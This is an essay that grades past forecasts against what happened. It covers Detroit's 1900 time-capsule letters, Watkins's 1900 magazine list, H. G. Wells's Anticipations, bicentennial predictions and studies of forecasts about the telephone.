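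One prediction in the selection arguably came true. Frederick Ingram (1900), who ran the public lighting commission, predicted that a central plant would burn the city's refuse for heat, light and power, with a free public bath house attached. When Archer opened the box, a large incinerator in Detroit had been turning rubbish into electricity and steam heat for about a decade, though it had no bath house. Readers who knew only the museum's five examples would put the hit rate close to zero, which is too low.

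### The car industry

Within fifteen years of the 1900 letters, Detroit was the centre of the world's car industry. Ten of the letters, including those on manufacturing, trade, suburbs and the city's growth, contain no prediction of this, although the city already had carmakers. Ransom Olds had built a car factory on Jefferson Avenue, and Henry Ford's first car company was about to fail.

Two letters mention automobiles in passing. In her account of the city's social life, Lucy Trowbridge Miller (1900) listed the automobile as a new amusement at the country club, along with golf and steam yachts. The police commissioners mentioned "Automobile patrol wagons" only to say that the tubes would replace them. An inventory of police property (Detroit Historical Society, 1900) includes buggies, sleighs and 25 saddles. The commissioners therefore expected motor vehicles to come into use and be replaced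 within the century, but police still transport prisoners in them.

Charles Freer (1900), who had made a fortune from railway cars, came closest. He wrote that Detroit would rank high in inventing, adopting and possibly making new means of transport, and that its factories would turn to products "as yet, unknown". This is a good description of what happened, but his list of transport "by rail by water, underground and in the air" left out roads.

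The letter-writers could have predicted better from what people knew then. In December 1899 the Buffalo News wrote, "The horse must go", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newspapers Turn the Page to 1900*. Opinion in Detroit was less settled. Hour Detroit's *Detroit’s Ride from Horse to Horsepower* recounts that in February 1900 a trade journal for horseshoers, which had an obvious interest in the matter, predicted that horseless carriages would be partly a fad. The letter-writers deserve more blame for failing to predict that people would buy cars than for failing to predict that Detroit would build them, which was harder to foresee because companies in many American cities were making cars in 1900.

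The omission also explains much of the error in the population forecasts. Jobs in car factories helped more than double the city's population between 1910 and 1920. Cars later made it easier to live outside the city and drive in, which is one of several reasons Detroit lost almost half of its people after 1950. Scripps had adjusted the growth rate sensibly, but a smooth curve could not account for either the boom or the later decline.

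### Letters from Boston and Atlanta

Around 1880, Captain Robert Forbes had already predicted that people would travel between Boston and San Francisco by pneumatic tube, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *1880 forecast*. He also expected ships to calm the Atlantic by pouring oil on it, and referees to settle wars. His letter was one of 27 that a Massachusetts militia company sealed in a box and its successors opened a century later.

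Major Charles Stevens, the company's commander, predicted more modestly that people in the larger cities would eventually use electric light in their homes. He was right, though this was not yet obvious, since Edison had demonstrated a practical bulb only in 1879. Edward Horton, a clergyman, dismissed flying machines as "a pipe dream" and the bicycle as "a useless novelty". His error about bicycles is more surprising because people were already riding them, and he seems to have assumed that others would not want what he disliked.

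In 1930 the company added a second box, containing letters from presidents and other dignitaries, to be opened in 1980. Calvin Coolidge promised more progress in fifty years than in the last three hundred, a claim that can't be measured. The Earl of Denbigh warned the Americans of 1980 that Russia would be "a great danger", and most of them would have agreed.

A 1959 letter from Atlanta, published by the Atlanta History Center, avoids some of the trouble with Detroit's boundaries because it specifies the metropolitan area. In it, the newspaper columnist Leo Aikman predicted that "Greater Atlanta" would be "a metropolitan area of 2,500,000" in 1998. The area passed 2.5 million in the 1980s and had well over three million people by 1998, partly because the federal government kept adding counties to its official definition. Aikman also predicted that a court would abolish Georgia's county unit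 system, a voting rule that favoured rural counties, and the US Supreme Court did so in 1963. He expected commuters to travel by helicopter, with an aerial traffic patrol. Helicopters were already flying in 1959, but they have remained too expensive and noisy for most commuters.

### Bicentennial predictions by experts and the public

The 200th anniversary of American independence, in 1976, prompted many predictions, often for 2000 or 2026. The Washington Post ran a feature on life in 2026. In *The Washington Post predicted how tech will advance 50 years ago*, Pal (2026) credited the feature with foreseeing smartphones, solar energy and gene editing, and called its success rate "humbling".

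All three technologies already existed in early form in 1976. Motorola had demonstrated a hand-held mobile phone in 1973, biologists had first moved genes between organisms by splicing DNA that same year, and solar cells had powered satellites since 1958. Predicting that these technologies were feasible was therefore less remarkable. Their adoption was harder to foresee, because in 1976 solar panels were far too expensive to compete with power stations and no shop sold a pocket-sized mobile phone. Three correct predictions also don't establish an accuracy rate without a count of the incorrect ones.

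Deseret News (2026), a Utah newspaper, found that most adults who made bicentennial predictions had dwelt on overpopulation and famine. A common prediction was that people would have run out of food and land by now and might be living in the ocean. The newspaper calls overpopulation a myth, citing today's falling birth rates. That isn't quite fair to the forecasters, because the world's population did roughly double, from a little over four billion to more than eight. They were right to expect many more people but wrong about the effect, since food production grew faster than population.

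The experts of the time tended to write about how humanity ought to organise itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reviewed predictions that a sister newspaper, the Daily News, had collected fifty years earlier from more than 30 prominent Philadelphians. The most ambitious came from Buckminster Fuller, the architect and inventor who popularised the geodesic dome. He foresaw a collectivist, space-faring society, and thought people could still be alive on Earth in 2025 only if they had provided "abundant life support and accommodation for all humans". This prediction is unusually easy to test, and it was wrong. More than eight billion people were alive in 2025, and many had neither enough food nor a decent home. Fuller's statement could be read more kindly as a warning, but people did not make the changes he demanded and the disaster still didn't come.

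In July 1976, *National Geographic* published a conversation about the future among five well-known thinkers, which College Towns' *Bicentennial on Semiquincentennial* revisits. That month, a newspaper in Iowa City asked nine schoolchildren to write about their town in 2026, according to Our Iowa Heritage (2026).

The largest collection came from the Atlantic Richfield Company (ARCO), an oil company that placed advertisements in newspapers, in magazines and on television inviting Americans to describe life in 2076, the country's tricentennial year. Mental Floss' *11 Areas of Future Life Covered in The Tricentennial Report* recounts that some 60,000 people wrote in and that ARCO published a selection as *The Tricentennial Report*. The report's introduction compared the exercise to a radio phone-in, an apt comparison because respondents chose themselves, and even 60,000 of them may not resemble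 the public. Nobody can fully judge their predictions until 2076.

### Children in 1976 and in 2026

Children's predictions from the bicentennial are easier to check, since most were about the year 2000. *Kids of 2026 Make Futuristic Predictions* (Novak, 2026) compares some of them with answers the New York Times had just collected from 10-year-olds about 2050. Children in both groups expected artificial limbs, robot servants, homes under the sea, a third world war and a shortage of jobs.

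The likeness is real but easy to overrate, because Novak had gathered the older predictions over many years and chose them to match the new ones by theme, while the Times had asked only a handful of children. Popular culture may also account for some of the overlap. Novak traces the bionic limbs predicted in 1976 to *The Six Million Dollar Man*, a television series about a man with artificial body parts, and the undersea homes partly to Jacques Cousteau's documentaries.

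In the 1970s, children mostly thought that everyone would have a robot by 2000. In 2026, a child from Denver said that "higher-class citizens" would own robot butlers and that other people would lose their jobs to AI.

Several of the older predictions came from Steubenville, a working-class town in Ohio, where the local newspaper printed dozens in February 1977. Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Great Depression and Ladies on the Moon* attributes their pessimism to a weak economy and lost faith in government after Watergate and Vietnam. Pietro Sincropi, aged 12, expected more youth unemployment by 2000, solar-powered cars, and higher prices for petrol and gold. Youth unemployment was lower in 2000 than in 1977, and solar cars were rare experiments. Petrol and gold cost more in dollars but less after inflation, and he did not specify which measure he meant.

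Mary Bohen, from the same town, wrongly predicted that 2000 would have robot teachers, robot maids and round buildings. She also predicted "a pocket computer that has everything you can name", which describes a smartphone better than anything Fuller wrote and was less than ten years early. But pocket calculators were already cheap in 1977, and one line from dozens of letters doesn't show that schoolchildren were better forecasters than inventors.

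Detroit's civic leaders, Philadelphia's experts and Steubenville's children didn't answer the same questions, so their predictions can't be compared directly. Each group mostly wrote about its own concerns. The leaders wrote about the size and territory of their city, the experts about the organisation of society, and the children about gadgets, jobs and war.

An opinion poll avoids this problem, because everyone answers the same questions and the pollster counts every answer. In 1998 Gallup asked Americans about life in 2025. Most expected a deadly new disease, and Covid-19 arrived, though after AIDS, another new disease within 27 years was a fairly safe prediction. Most also expected more crime, but there was less. Crime had already been falling for several years when Gallup asked, so extending the trend would have given a better answer than the public's.

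## A magazine list of 1900 and H. G. Wells's book of 1901

In the month that Detroit's mayor sealed his box of letters, the Ladies' Home Journal (1900), an American women's magazine, printed a page of predictions for the next hundred years. The writer, John Elfreth Watkins Jr., said he had asked "the wisest and most careful men" in American science and learning each to forecast his own field. A year later the English novelist H. G. Wells published a book in which he tried to reason out what the new century would bring, beginning with engines and roads. The two texts cover many of the same subjects over roughly the same period, so they allow a rough comparison between collecting opinions and reasoning from causes.

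Watkins didn't name his experts or say how many there were. Gizmodo's *The Next Hundred Years (Milwaukee Herold und Seebote, 1901)* describes him as the author of many detective and mystery novels. Readers can't tell from his page how much came from scientists and how much he added himself.

### Grading Watkins's list

The page has 28 short paragraphs, each with its own heading, and more than a hundred separate claims. The Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900* points out that the claims under one heading are often barely related. One paragraph, for instance, predicts both that the letters C, X and Q will be abolished and that English will be the most spoken language, followed by Russian. The table therefore takes twelve individual claims. It gives each one two possible marks, one from a lenient grader who accepts any reasonable reading and one from a strict grader who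 holds Watkins to his exact words.

| Prediction | Situation around 2000 | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 to 500 million people in "America and its possessions" | 286 million | Right | Wrong |
| Americans one to two inches taller | Men two to three inches taller | Right | Unclear |
| No C, X or Q in the everyday alphabet | All three still in use | Wrong | Wrong |
| Photographs telegraphed from any distance and published within an hour | Newspapers' websites could do it in minutes | Right | Right |
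| Cars cheaper than horses were in 1900 | New cars cost more, many used ones less | Right | Wrong |
| Trains normally at 120 mph, expresses at 150 mph | One American express reached 150 mph | Right | Wrong |
| New York to Liverpool in two days by ship | About seven hours by air, but no such ship | Right | Wrong |
| Horses in harness as rare as yoked oxen in 1900 | Rare outside Amish farms and tourist carriages | Right | Right |
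| Airships unable to compete for passengers or freight | True of airships, false of aeroplanes | Right | Wrong |
| Wireless telephone calls from mid-Atlantic to Chicago | Routine | Right | Right |
| No coal for heating or cooking | Few homes burned it, but power stations did | Right | Wrong |
| Mosquitoes, flies and roaches practically exterminated | Still common | Wrong | Wrong |

The lenient grader gives Watkins a hit rate of 83% (ten of twelve), while the strict one gives him 27% (three of eleven, leaving out the unclear claim about height). A different set of twelve claims would produce different figures, but probably a similar gap between the graders.

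The population forecast shows how much a reading can change. The official count for 2000 is in the title of the Census Bureau's *Census 2000 Shows Resident Population of 281,421,906* (2000). Puerto Rico, the other island territories and Americans stationed abroad bring the total to 286,197,128, according to the Census Bureau's *Population and Housing Units*. Even the bottom of Watkins's range is 22% higher than that. The country had grown by about 21% in the 1890s, to 76 million, and the same rate for another century would have given

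$$76 \text{ million} \times 1.21^{10} \approx 511 \text{ million}.$$

The top of the range is therefore close to a simple extrapolation. The bottom implies growth of 16.5% per decade, but the actual rate was 14%. Whoever made the forecast expected growth to slow, as Scripps did for Detroit, but it slowed more than they expected.

However, America's possessions in 1900 included the Philippines, which became independent in 1946 and had about 76 million people in 2000. Including them brings the total to 362 million, which is within the predicted range. Watkins also predicted that Nicaragua, Mexico and many of the republics further south would join the Union, and Mexico alone would have added nearly 100 million. A reader commenting on The Saturday Evening Post (2011), whose sister magazine had printed the list, noted that the forecast looks too low if it covers all of Latin America. The forecast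 fits only if we assume borders that Watkins got wrong.

The Post's article marked the height prediction correct. It put the average American man's height at 66 to 67 inches in 1900 and 69 inches in 2000. That gain of two to three inches is at or above the top of Watkins's range. Heights have since fallen. Komlos (2025), in *The decline in the physical stature of the U.S. population*, found that US-born white men born between 1995 and 2003 averaged 177.1 cm, down from 178.7 cm for those born in 1980–84. The other five groups in the study also became shorter, by 0.7 to 2 cm. These losses are all less than an inch, so they are smaller than the century's gain.

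Watkins also wrote that the American would live "fifty years instead of thirty-five". According to the Post, life expectancy was already 47.8 years in 1900 and reached 77 by 2000. He was right that people would live longer but greatly underestimated the increase. His figure of thirty-five may have been the average age at death, which is lower than life expectancy in a young and growing population.

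For cars, the Post converted the 1900 price of a work horse, $225 to $250, to about $6,400 in modern money. It concluded that this would buy a cheap new import, making the prediction "just barely true". That was generous, since the cheapest new cars on sale in the United States in 2011 cost about $10,000. But the prediction had come true within 25 years. Ford sold the Model T for as little as $260 in the mid-1920s, when prices had roughly doubled since 1900, so after inflation a new car cost about half as much as a horse had in 1900. The prediction later became doubtful again, as people bought larger and safer cars.

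Whether some of Watkins's predictions came true depends on the country. The Post excused his train prediction because fast trains were running, "Just not in the United States", and a Swedish reader made the same argument for his claim that university would be free to everyone. But Watkins was writing about Americans. Amtrak's Acela service reached 150 mph on a short stretch of track when it opened in December 2000, about three weeks before his deadline, while ordinary American trains were much slower than the 120 mph he predicted. The journey from New York to San Francisco, which he said would take a day and a night, took about three days.

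Other verdicts depend on whether a prediction had to get the machine right or only the result. Scientific American's *Remembrance of Things Future*, a humorous column, rated "To England in two days" as "close enough" because of air travel. Watkins had described electric ships gliding on a film of air at more than 60 mph. Hovercraft, which work on much the same principle, later carried cars across the English Channel but not across the Atlantic. Watkins was also right that homes would stop using coal, but for the wrong reason. He expected coal to become scarce and expensive and water power to replace it. Homes mostly switched to oil, gas and electricity, while coal stayed cheap enough to generate about half of US electricity in 2000.

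Of the three predictions that satisfy even the strict grader, the one about photographs extended an existing technology. Watkins wrote that people were already telegraphing photographs over short distances. The prediction about horses is more impressive. He expected motor vehicles to replace every horse-drawn one, including ploughs and hay-wagons. That same month, Detroit's leading citizens barely mentioned the car.

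### From engines to suburbs

In *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, Wells (1902) gave up an earlier forecast. He had expected London to keep packing people into "gigantic tenement houses", because its population had multiplied by seven in a hundred years and he assumed it would do so again. He now dismissed this as a "rule-of-three sum" and analysed the causes of a city's growth instead.

Wells begins his argument with the engine. The motors of 1901 were clumsy and left an "exasperating trail of stench", but so many people were working on them that he assumed somebody would soon build a light, quiet and clean one. He expected this to lead to trucks for goods, motor buses, and private cars that could cover 300 miles in a day. He called this "fairly safe prophesying".

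Wells went further and predicted that bus companies competing with suburban railways would find horses in their way and so seek the right to build private roads for fast motor traffic. These roads would be wide, surfaced with good asphalt or, more probably, some entirely new material, and would keep traffic in opposite directions apart. Bridges would carry the streams of traffic across each other where the roads branched. Railways would survive by carrying coal, timber and other heavy goods.

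He then turned speed into a map. Wells assumed that people would spend at most an hour travelling to work and an hour coming back. The edge of a city is then as far as a commuter can travel in an hour, and its area is

$$A = \pi (v \times 1 \text{ hour})^2,$$

where $v$ is the speed of travel. Doubling the speed makes four times as much land available.

| Way of travelling | Miles in an hour | Available area (square miles) |
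|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 | 50 |
| By horse | 8 | 200 |
| Cheap motor or rail travel | 30 | 2,800 |
| Fast travel for the better-off | 100 | 31,400 |

People would not have to use all this land, so Wells asked what kept them near the centre. One reason was shops, but he expected the telephone and a cheap parcel post to make living near them less important. Schools and doctors would follow their customers out, and many businesses could leave too. Theatres and fashionable shops would stay, because people enjoy crowds. He concluded that by 2000 a Londoner might live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter, and that the country from Washington to Albany would be within reach of New York and Philadelphia.

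Most of this chain of predictions came true. Trucks, buses and cars spread, engineers built special roads with bridges at the junctions, and cities expanded along them. William K. Vanderbilt II opened a private motor road on Long Island in 1908, within the decade Wells had suggested. But Wells also imagined thousands of miles of such roads by 1910, which was decades too early. Germany built most of its first motorways in the 1930s, and the United States began its interstate system in 1956. Governments paid for most of these roads, and by then there was little horse traffic left for drivers to avoid.

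He was less accurate about how far and how large cities would grow. The average American commute in 2000 was about 25 minutes each way, less than half of his limit. Wells admitted that he could find no data for the populations of these spread-out cities, but still called it "fairly safe to assume" that London, Berlin and St Petersburg would each go well over 20 million. In 2000, London had about 7 million people, St Petersburg under 5 million and Berlin 3.4 million. He thought 40 million probable for New York, and The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* gives the metropolitan area's population as 19 million. As with Detroit, the total depends on the boundary, since the area within 100 miles of Manhattan includes Philadelphia and had roughly 30 million people. Wells explained why cities would spread, but his population totals did not follow from that argument.

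### Aircraft, submarines and tanks

In the chapter on transport, Wells put flying in a footnote. He believed it was coming, but not that it would ever become a "serious modification of transport and communication". "Man is not, for example, an albatross," he wrote, and unusual motions make him "sick and giddy". In the chapter on war, he expected a successful aeroplane "long before the year A.D. 2000, and very probably before 1950". The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Taken literally, his prediction was correct, but nobody who knew how close the invention was would have chosen 1950.

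Wells predicted that in war the side that controlled the air would bomb the other's camps and supplies, and that people all over the losing country would be "perpetually and constantly looking up". This was a good description of later wars, although the aircraft he pictured were partly balloons and rammed each other with steel prows.

Some journalists did better on passenger flight. ABC News' *1900 Predictions of the 20th Century* (2000) quotes Henry Litchfield West of the Washington Post, who expected "aerial cars" between large cities, "arriving and departing on fixed schedules and carrying their human cargoes". Theodore Waters, in the New York Herald, thought people could live 500 miles from the city and fly home every night, which is feasible but rare. The forecasts that prominent Americans made for the Chicago world's fair of 1893 had already included "We will navigate in the air", according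 to The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*. So many guesses were in print that somebody was likely to describe an airline. Newspapers around the turn of the century also told New Yorkers to expect 30 million neighbours and commuting by submarine, and the Secretary of the Navy thought that war would end.

Wells's worst error was about submarines. He wrote that his imagination "refuses to see any sort of submarine doing anything but suffocate its crew" and sink. He pictured sailors breathing foul air at four times normal pressure and firing torpedoes almost blind, while a fast ship waited to ram them. He thought that any vessel sent to attack merchant shipping would have "a very short run". The US Navy had already bought a working submarine in 1900. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in one morning, and by the end of the First World War submarines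 had sunk about 5,000 merchant ships.

Part of this was bad physics, because a submarine's hull takes the pressure of the water and the crew breathe air at close to normal pressure. Wells was also inconsistent, since he assumed that engineers would fix the noise and smell of cars but treated the bad air and poor visibility of submarines as permanent. He was more hopeful about passenger submarines. In another footnote, he praised the idea in *Twentieth Century Inventions* (Sutherland, 1901) of a rail along the sea bed to guide fast underwater ferries, which would spare travellers from seasickness.

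Wells predicted the tank but then rejected the idea. His "inductive reason" inclined him to expect a "land ironclad", and he noted that armoured trains were a first step. But he could picture only smashed wheels and "iron tortoises gallantly rushed by hidden men", and he admitted that he detested slow, defensive machines. The British army sent tanks into battle in 1916.

Watkins's list was right about both weapons. It predicted submarines that could stay underwater for days and destroy a whole navy, and "forts on wheels" that would replace cavalry charges. It gave no reasons, so we can't tell whether these predictions came from an expert's careful reasoning or just from Watkins's liking for dramatic weapons.

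### What "partly right" means

In 2007 Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, graded dozens of predictions from *Anticipations* in an article for *The Futurist*, a magazine about forecasting. He judged about 80% at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate", according to *The Wilson Quarterly*.

The "partly right" predictions therefore make up about a fifth of the total. The score would be 70% with half credit for them and 60% with none. The same choice mattered even more for the experts in *The Book of Predictions*. A generous grader could also call very different kinds of forecast partly right. A forecast of 40 million New Yorkers has the right direction but is too high by a factor of two. A forecast that people will fly, but that flying will hardly affect travel, is right about feasibility but wrong about effects.

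Even the 60% is hard to interpret, because *Anticipations* is a continuous argument without numbered predictions, and the scorer has to decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Trucks, buses, private cars, special roads and suburbs could count as five successes, but they all depend on one assumption about engines. If that assumption had been wrong, most of the five predictions would have failed. The Old Farmer's Almanac had a similar advantage when one dry winter counted as a success in several neighbouring regions.

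There is also no baseline for the 60%. Nobody asked other well-informed readers in 1901 what they expected, so we can't tell from the 60% how much Wells saw that they didn't. Crabtree (2008), in *Discovering the Future*, argued that many of the predictions were too specific and detailed to be guesswork or luck. That seems fair for the bridges and separated traffic of the motor roads, but it is less convincing for the vehicles themselves, which Wells described as "quite obviously coming even now".

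Crabtree credited much of Wells's success to his method, which Crabtree reconstructed largely from a lecture Wells gave in 1902. Wells argued that forecasters could infer the future from present facts, much as archaeologists infer the past from remains. He thought individual lives were unpredictable but large groups were not, a principle insurers use to set premiums. This fits his treatment of commuters, but the method didn't prevent errors elsewhere. He expected trained specialists to "supersede democracy and monarchy altogether", and he apparently never considered that women would go out to work in nearly the same numbers as men. The second failure is an omission, so it doesn't lower his hit rate. Wells was less confident by the 1930s. After working on the film *Things to Come* (1936), he said in a radio talk that he had found it very hard to imagine the hairstyles, clothes and furniture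 of the distant future.

### Causes or opinions

Watkins and Wells both expected motor vehicles to replace horses and people to move to the suburbs, and neither expected many passengers to travel by air. Both were also too impressed by devices then in the news. Watkins predicted that pneumatic tubes would deliver shopping in cities, and Wells predicted the same for parcels. After seeing accounts of the moving pavement at the Paris Exhibition of 1900, Wells designed one for a London railway tunnel, with seven parallel platforms, each going 4 mph faster than the last, up to 28 mph. He thought Londoners might have something like it in thirty or forty years, but they still take the train.

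Wells was better at predicting the effects of technology. Watkins's commuters live in suburbs and reach the office in a few minutes for a penny, but he doesn't connect this with the spread of cars. Wells explained how faster travel would make suburbs possible, and which businesses would move and which would stay. People in 1900 mostly got such forecasts wrong or didn't attempt them. Watkins, however, predicted submarines and tanks more accurately than Wells did.

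It is hard to say which method was more accurate overall, because nobody has graded both texts by the same rules. Crabtree's figures for Wells range from 60% to 80%, while the two graders of Watkins's twelve claims differ by 56 percentage points. That disagreement could easily be larger than any difference in accuracy between the methods.

Reasoning from causes has the advantage that readers can check it. Anyone in 1901 who knew how a submarine worked could have told Wells that his figure for the pressure was wrong, whereas a reader of Watkins could only believe him or not. But errors accumulate along a chain of reasoning. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all five are right is only 33% ($0.8^5$). Wells's chain about roads and cities did well partly because its first steps were already close to certain.

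The choice of texts is a bigger problem. The Post chose Watkins as a predictor who "deserves to be remembered" and said that most others are soon forgotten, which is selection bias. Wells's book is a little better as evidence, because he was already a well-known novelist and people would probably have kept it whatever it predicted. But Crabtree chose it for its "amazingly accurate" predictions, and Wells's reputation as a prophet also comes partly from later successes, such as his 1914 novel about atomic bombs.

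Wells knew of very few serious forecasts to compare with his own, though a bibliographer had told him of more than a hundred pamphlets and books of fiction about the future. A fairer test would start with a large collection of good and bad predictions, as later research did for American predictions made between 1876 and 1940. It would also separate the forecasters who gave reasons from those who only gave opinions.

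## American predictions of inventions and their effects, 1876–1940

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) took predictions Americans made in that period about new technologies and their effects, and compared them with what had happened by the 1970s. He included forecasters in general, not only the ones people remember.

Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on the way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

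### Fewer than half

A score below 50% isn't necessarily poor, since somebody guessing at random among many possible futures would be right much less often. The score also depends on when the scorer checks the predictions, especially if "on the way" counts as a success. Wang's *Technological predictions* gives examples from the magazine *Popular Mechanics*, several from the period that Wise studied. In 1938 the magazine predicted that a machine in the home would receive a newspaper by radio every morning, and said that only "certain technical details" stood in the way. In 1940 it predicted video calls. A scorer in 1976 might well have marked both wrong, because radio newspapers had never caught on and the telephone company AT&T had recently tried to sell a video telephone that hardly anyone wanted. Today people read the news and make video calls on phones that work by radio, so a lenient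 scorer would count both as correct.

Some predictions failed even given more time. In 1926 scientists talked of making food from coal and fats from petroleum, and in 1940 chemists were trying to make grass digestible so that people could sprinkle it on bread. Part of this was feasible, since a German factory made a kind of margarine from coal during the Second World War. Such foods did not become common because people had better things to eat.

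Wang had the impression that most of the magazine's predictions from before 1950 came true, a more favourable result than Wise's. But Wang was reading a short illustrated book of selected predictions and didn't count them. He also had about forty more years of inventions to match them with than Wise did.

### Experts and sceptics

Wise's result on expertise is surprising, because an electrical engineer should know more than a clergyman about the future of electricity. Experts may have attempted harder questions. Or their knowledge may have helped with only part of the problem, because engineers know what they can build, but a forecast can also depend on what people will buy.

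Lee de Forest and S. C. Gilfillan illustrate the second explanation. De Forest invented the vacuum tube that made it practical to amplify radio signals, so few people were better qualified to judge television. According to Caslon Analytics' web guide *forecasting*, he allowed in 1926 that television might be technically feasible, but wrote that "commercially and financially I consider it an impossibility". Gilfillan was in his early twenties and had invented nothing comparable when he made his prediction in 1912. According to Elon University's *1870s*, a history of the telephone, he predicted that talking films or an "electric vision apparatus" would let millions of people watch the same performance. He thought these inventions would become cheap enough for every home, and called the result "the home theatre of 1930". Most American homes had a television by the mid-1950s, so Gilfillan was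 about 25 years too early, but he was right about the market that de Forest had dismissed.

De Forest's claim was also a prediction of no change. Answering "it won't happen" would have easily beaten the psychics in *The Book of Predictions*, but predictions of no change did no better than predictions of change in Wise's sample. This is probably because people seldom deny a change unless somebody else expects it. Inventors were already demonstrating television in 1926, which is why people argued that it would not sell.

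### Why effects are harder

A prediction about an invention's effect can fail because people never use the invention widely, or because they do but the predicted result doesn't follow. As in Wells's chain of reasoning, the chances multiply, so if each of the two steps has a 60% chance, the effect has only a 36% chance. Predictions about effects could therefore score worse than predictions about inventions even if forecasters were equally good at predicting both steps.

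Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and people came to use it widely. His company's system had nearly 600,000 telephones by 1900 and 5.8 million by 1910, according to Elon University. If predictions about the telephone's effects were still wrong, then an invention's effects must be difficult to predict even when people adopt it widely.

### Pool's study of the telephone

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected 186 predictions about the telephone, spanning 65 years, in his book *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983). Book and Frontani, who later reused his method, describe it in *Forecasting the Internet* (2002). Pool recorded who made each prediction and what field it concerned, then sorted the predictions by form. The table lists his four forms, with an example of each.

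| Form of prediction | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The telephone will have a certain use | Callers will see each other (1878) | Rare until the 2000s, now routine |
| It will have a certain use, and this will change society | A world telephone system will require a common language and bring peace | A world system, but no common language or peace |
| Wide use will change society | People will move out of cities | Many did, with help from cars |
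| Anything else | Telephones could work without wires (1891) | Correct |

Predictions are easier to classify by form than to check for accuracy. When Book and Frontani's coders sorted 244 predictions about the Internet into the same four forms, they agreed at least 89% of the time. But Book and Frontani did not try to judge whether the predictions were right, because most were too vague to measure.

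John J. Carty, who became AT&T's chief engineer, made the predictions about both wireless telephones and world peace. In 1891 he thought that only the Earth's curvature would limit the range of a wireless telephone. This was too cautious, because the upper atmosphere reflects some radio waves back to the ground beyond the horizon. In 1915 his engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris, where they used the Eiffel Tower as the receiving aerial. They had to share the tower with the French army, which was fighting the Germans in northern France. Carty's expert knowledge of the telephone didn't help him foresee its effect on war.

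Some early forecasters expected the telephone to bring music and lectures into the home. But Bell told investors in 1878 that wires would let people in any two places in a city speak to each other, and his company was already advertising the telephone for conversation. The news site Quartz is therefore too harsh on the forecasters when it describes music and lectures as the main expectation and says that this "completely missed" personal conversation.

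Companies did try broadcasting by wire. A telephone newspaper in Budapest began in 1893 and read news and played concerts to subscribers for decades. A similar service in Newark, New Jersey, opened in 1911 and lasted little more than a year. Radio stations took over the business in the 1920s because they could reach any number of listeners without running a wire to each house. The forecasters were right that people would want entertainment at home, but most people got it by radio rather than by wire.

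**Skyscrapers and suburbs.** Writers credited the telephone with both crowding cities and moving people out to the suburbs. The journalist Rayman reports that experts on cities claimed as early as 1902 that the telephone had made skyscrapers possible, because people no longer had to be on the ground to do business. Carty later argued that without telephones, the messengers in a tall office building would need so many lifts that little room would be left for offices.

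This was hardly a forecast, since Chicago and New York already had skyscrapers. The prediction that people would move out of cities was closer to a forecast. The suburbs' share of the American population rose from about 15% in 1940 to half in 2000. Wells had also expected the telephone to help people live further from shops, but this was only one part of an argument that began with faster travel.

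Pool thought the telephone had helped cause both changes, first by letting companies put their offices downtown, away from their factories, and later by letting other businesses leave the centre altogether. This is plausible, but an explanation that covers both crowding and spreading out would have fitted almost any city. The historian Claude Fischer objected in *America Calling* (1992), as Rayman recounts, that nobody could prove the telephone had caused any of these things. Lifts and steel frames arrived at about the same time as the telephone, and trams and cars also helped people move out. A scorer can check whether suburbs grew, but not whether they would have grown without telephones.

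Fischer's objection also affects how to read Wise's result. Some predictions about effects may have scored badly because nobody could confirm them, rather than because they were wrong.

**Rural isolation.** Forecasters also said that the telephone would reduce loneliness, which mattered most on farms, where the nearest neighbour might be a mile away. Farmers evidently valued it, since almost 39% of American farms had a telephone by 1920, slightly more than the share of all households. Several farms usually shared a line, and families listened in on their neighbours' calls. Elon University counts this as a loss of privacy, but it probably also gave families some company.

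The prediction therefore looks right, though nobody measured loneliness before and after. Forecasters did not expect farmers to give up their telephones, but only a quarter of farms had one in 1940. Farm incomes had collapsed, and many families who had to choose between the telephone and the car kept the car, which also took them to see their neighbours.

**Crime.** Elon University's summary of Pool's collection includes predictions that the telephone would help the police and others that it would help criminals. Both came true. Police departments began installing call boxes on street corners in the 1880s. In the 1920s Roy Olmstead, a former Seattle policeman, ran a large bootlegging business by telephone until federal agents tapped his lines and used the calls to convict him.

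Pool found that journalists and reformers made the bolder claim that the telephone would defeat crime, but telephone builders and police did not. The journalists seem to have pictured a victim calling for help and overlooked that a burglar could have a telephone too.

### Technical knowledge and the market

Pool concluded that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Most predictions in his collection touched on the economics of telephone service, but few contained any real analysis of the market.

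Bell's letter to investors in March 1878 is the clearest example of a prediction about both a technology and its market. Most customers then rented telephones in pairs to connect two places, such as a shop and a warehouse. Bell proposed running wires under the streets and into each building, as gas and water companies already did with pipes. The wires would meet at a central office, where an operator could connect any two of them. He also expected wires to link the central offices of different cities. The technical part was an exchange that could connect the lines, and the first commercial one had opened in Connecticut only two months earlier. The market part was that a telephone becomes more useful to each customer as more people get one. AT&T completed a line from New York to San Francisco in 1915.

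William Orton, the president of the telegraph company Western Union, turned down an offer to buy all of Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 late in 1876, according to American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026). There were no telephone exchanges yet, and Western Union already had a profitable way to send messages between cities. Orton soon changed his mind, and within about a year his company was in the telephone business with instruments by other inventors. It withdrew in 1879 after Bell's company sued.

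Two popular stories about people dismissing the telephone are weak evidence of what Americans predicted. In one, a Western Union committee called the plan to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it", but Elon University notes that some historians think the committee's report is apocryphal. The university also quotes President Rutherford B. Hayes as asking in 1876 who would ever want to use a telephone. Hayes didn't become president until March 1877, and he soon had a telephone in the White House.

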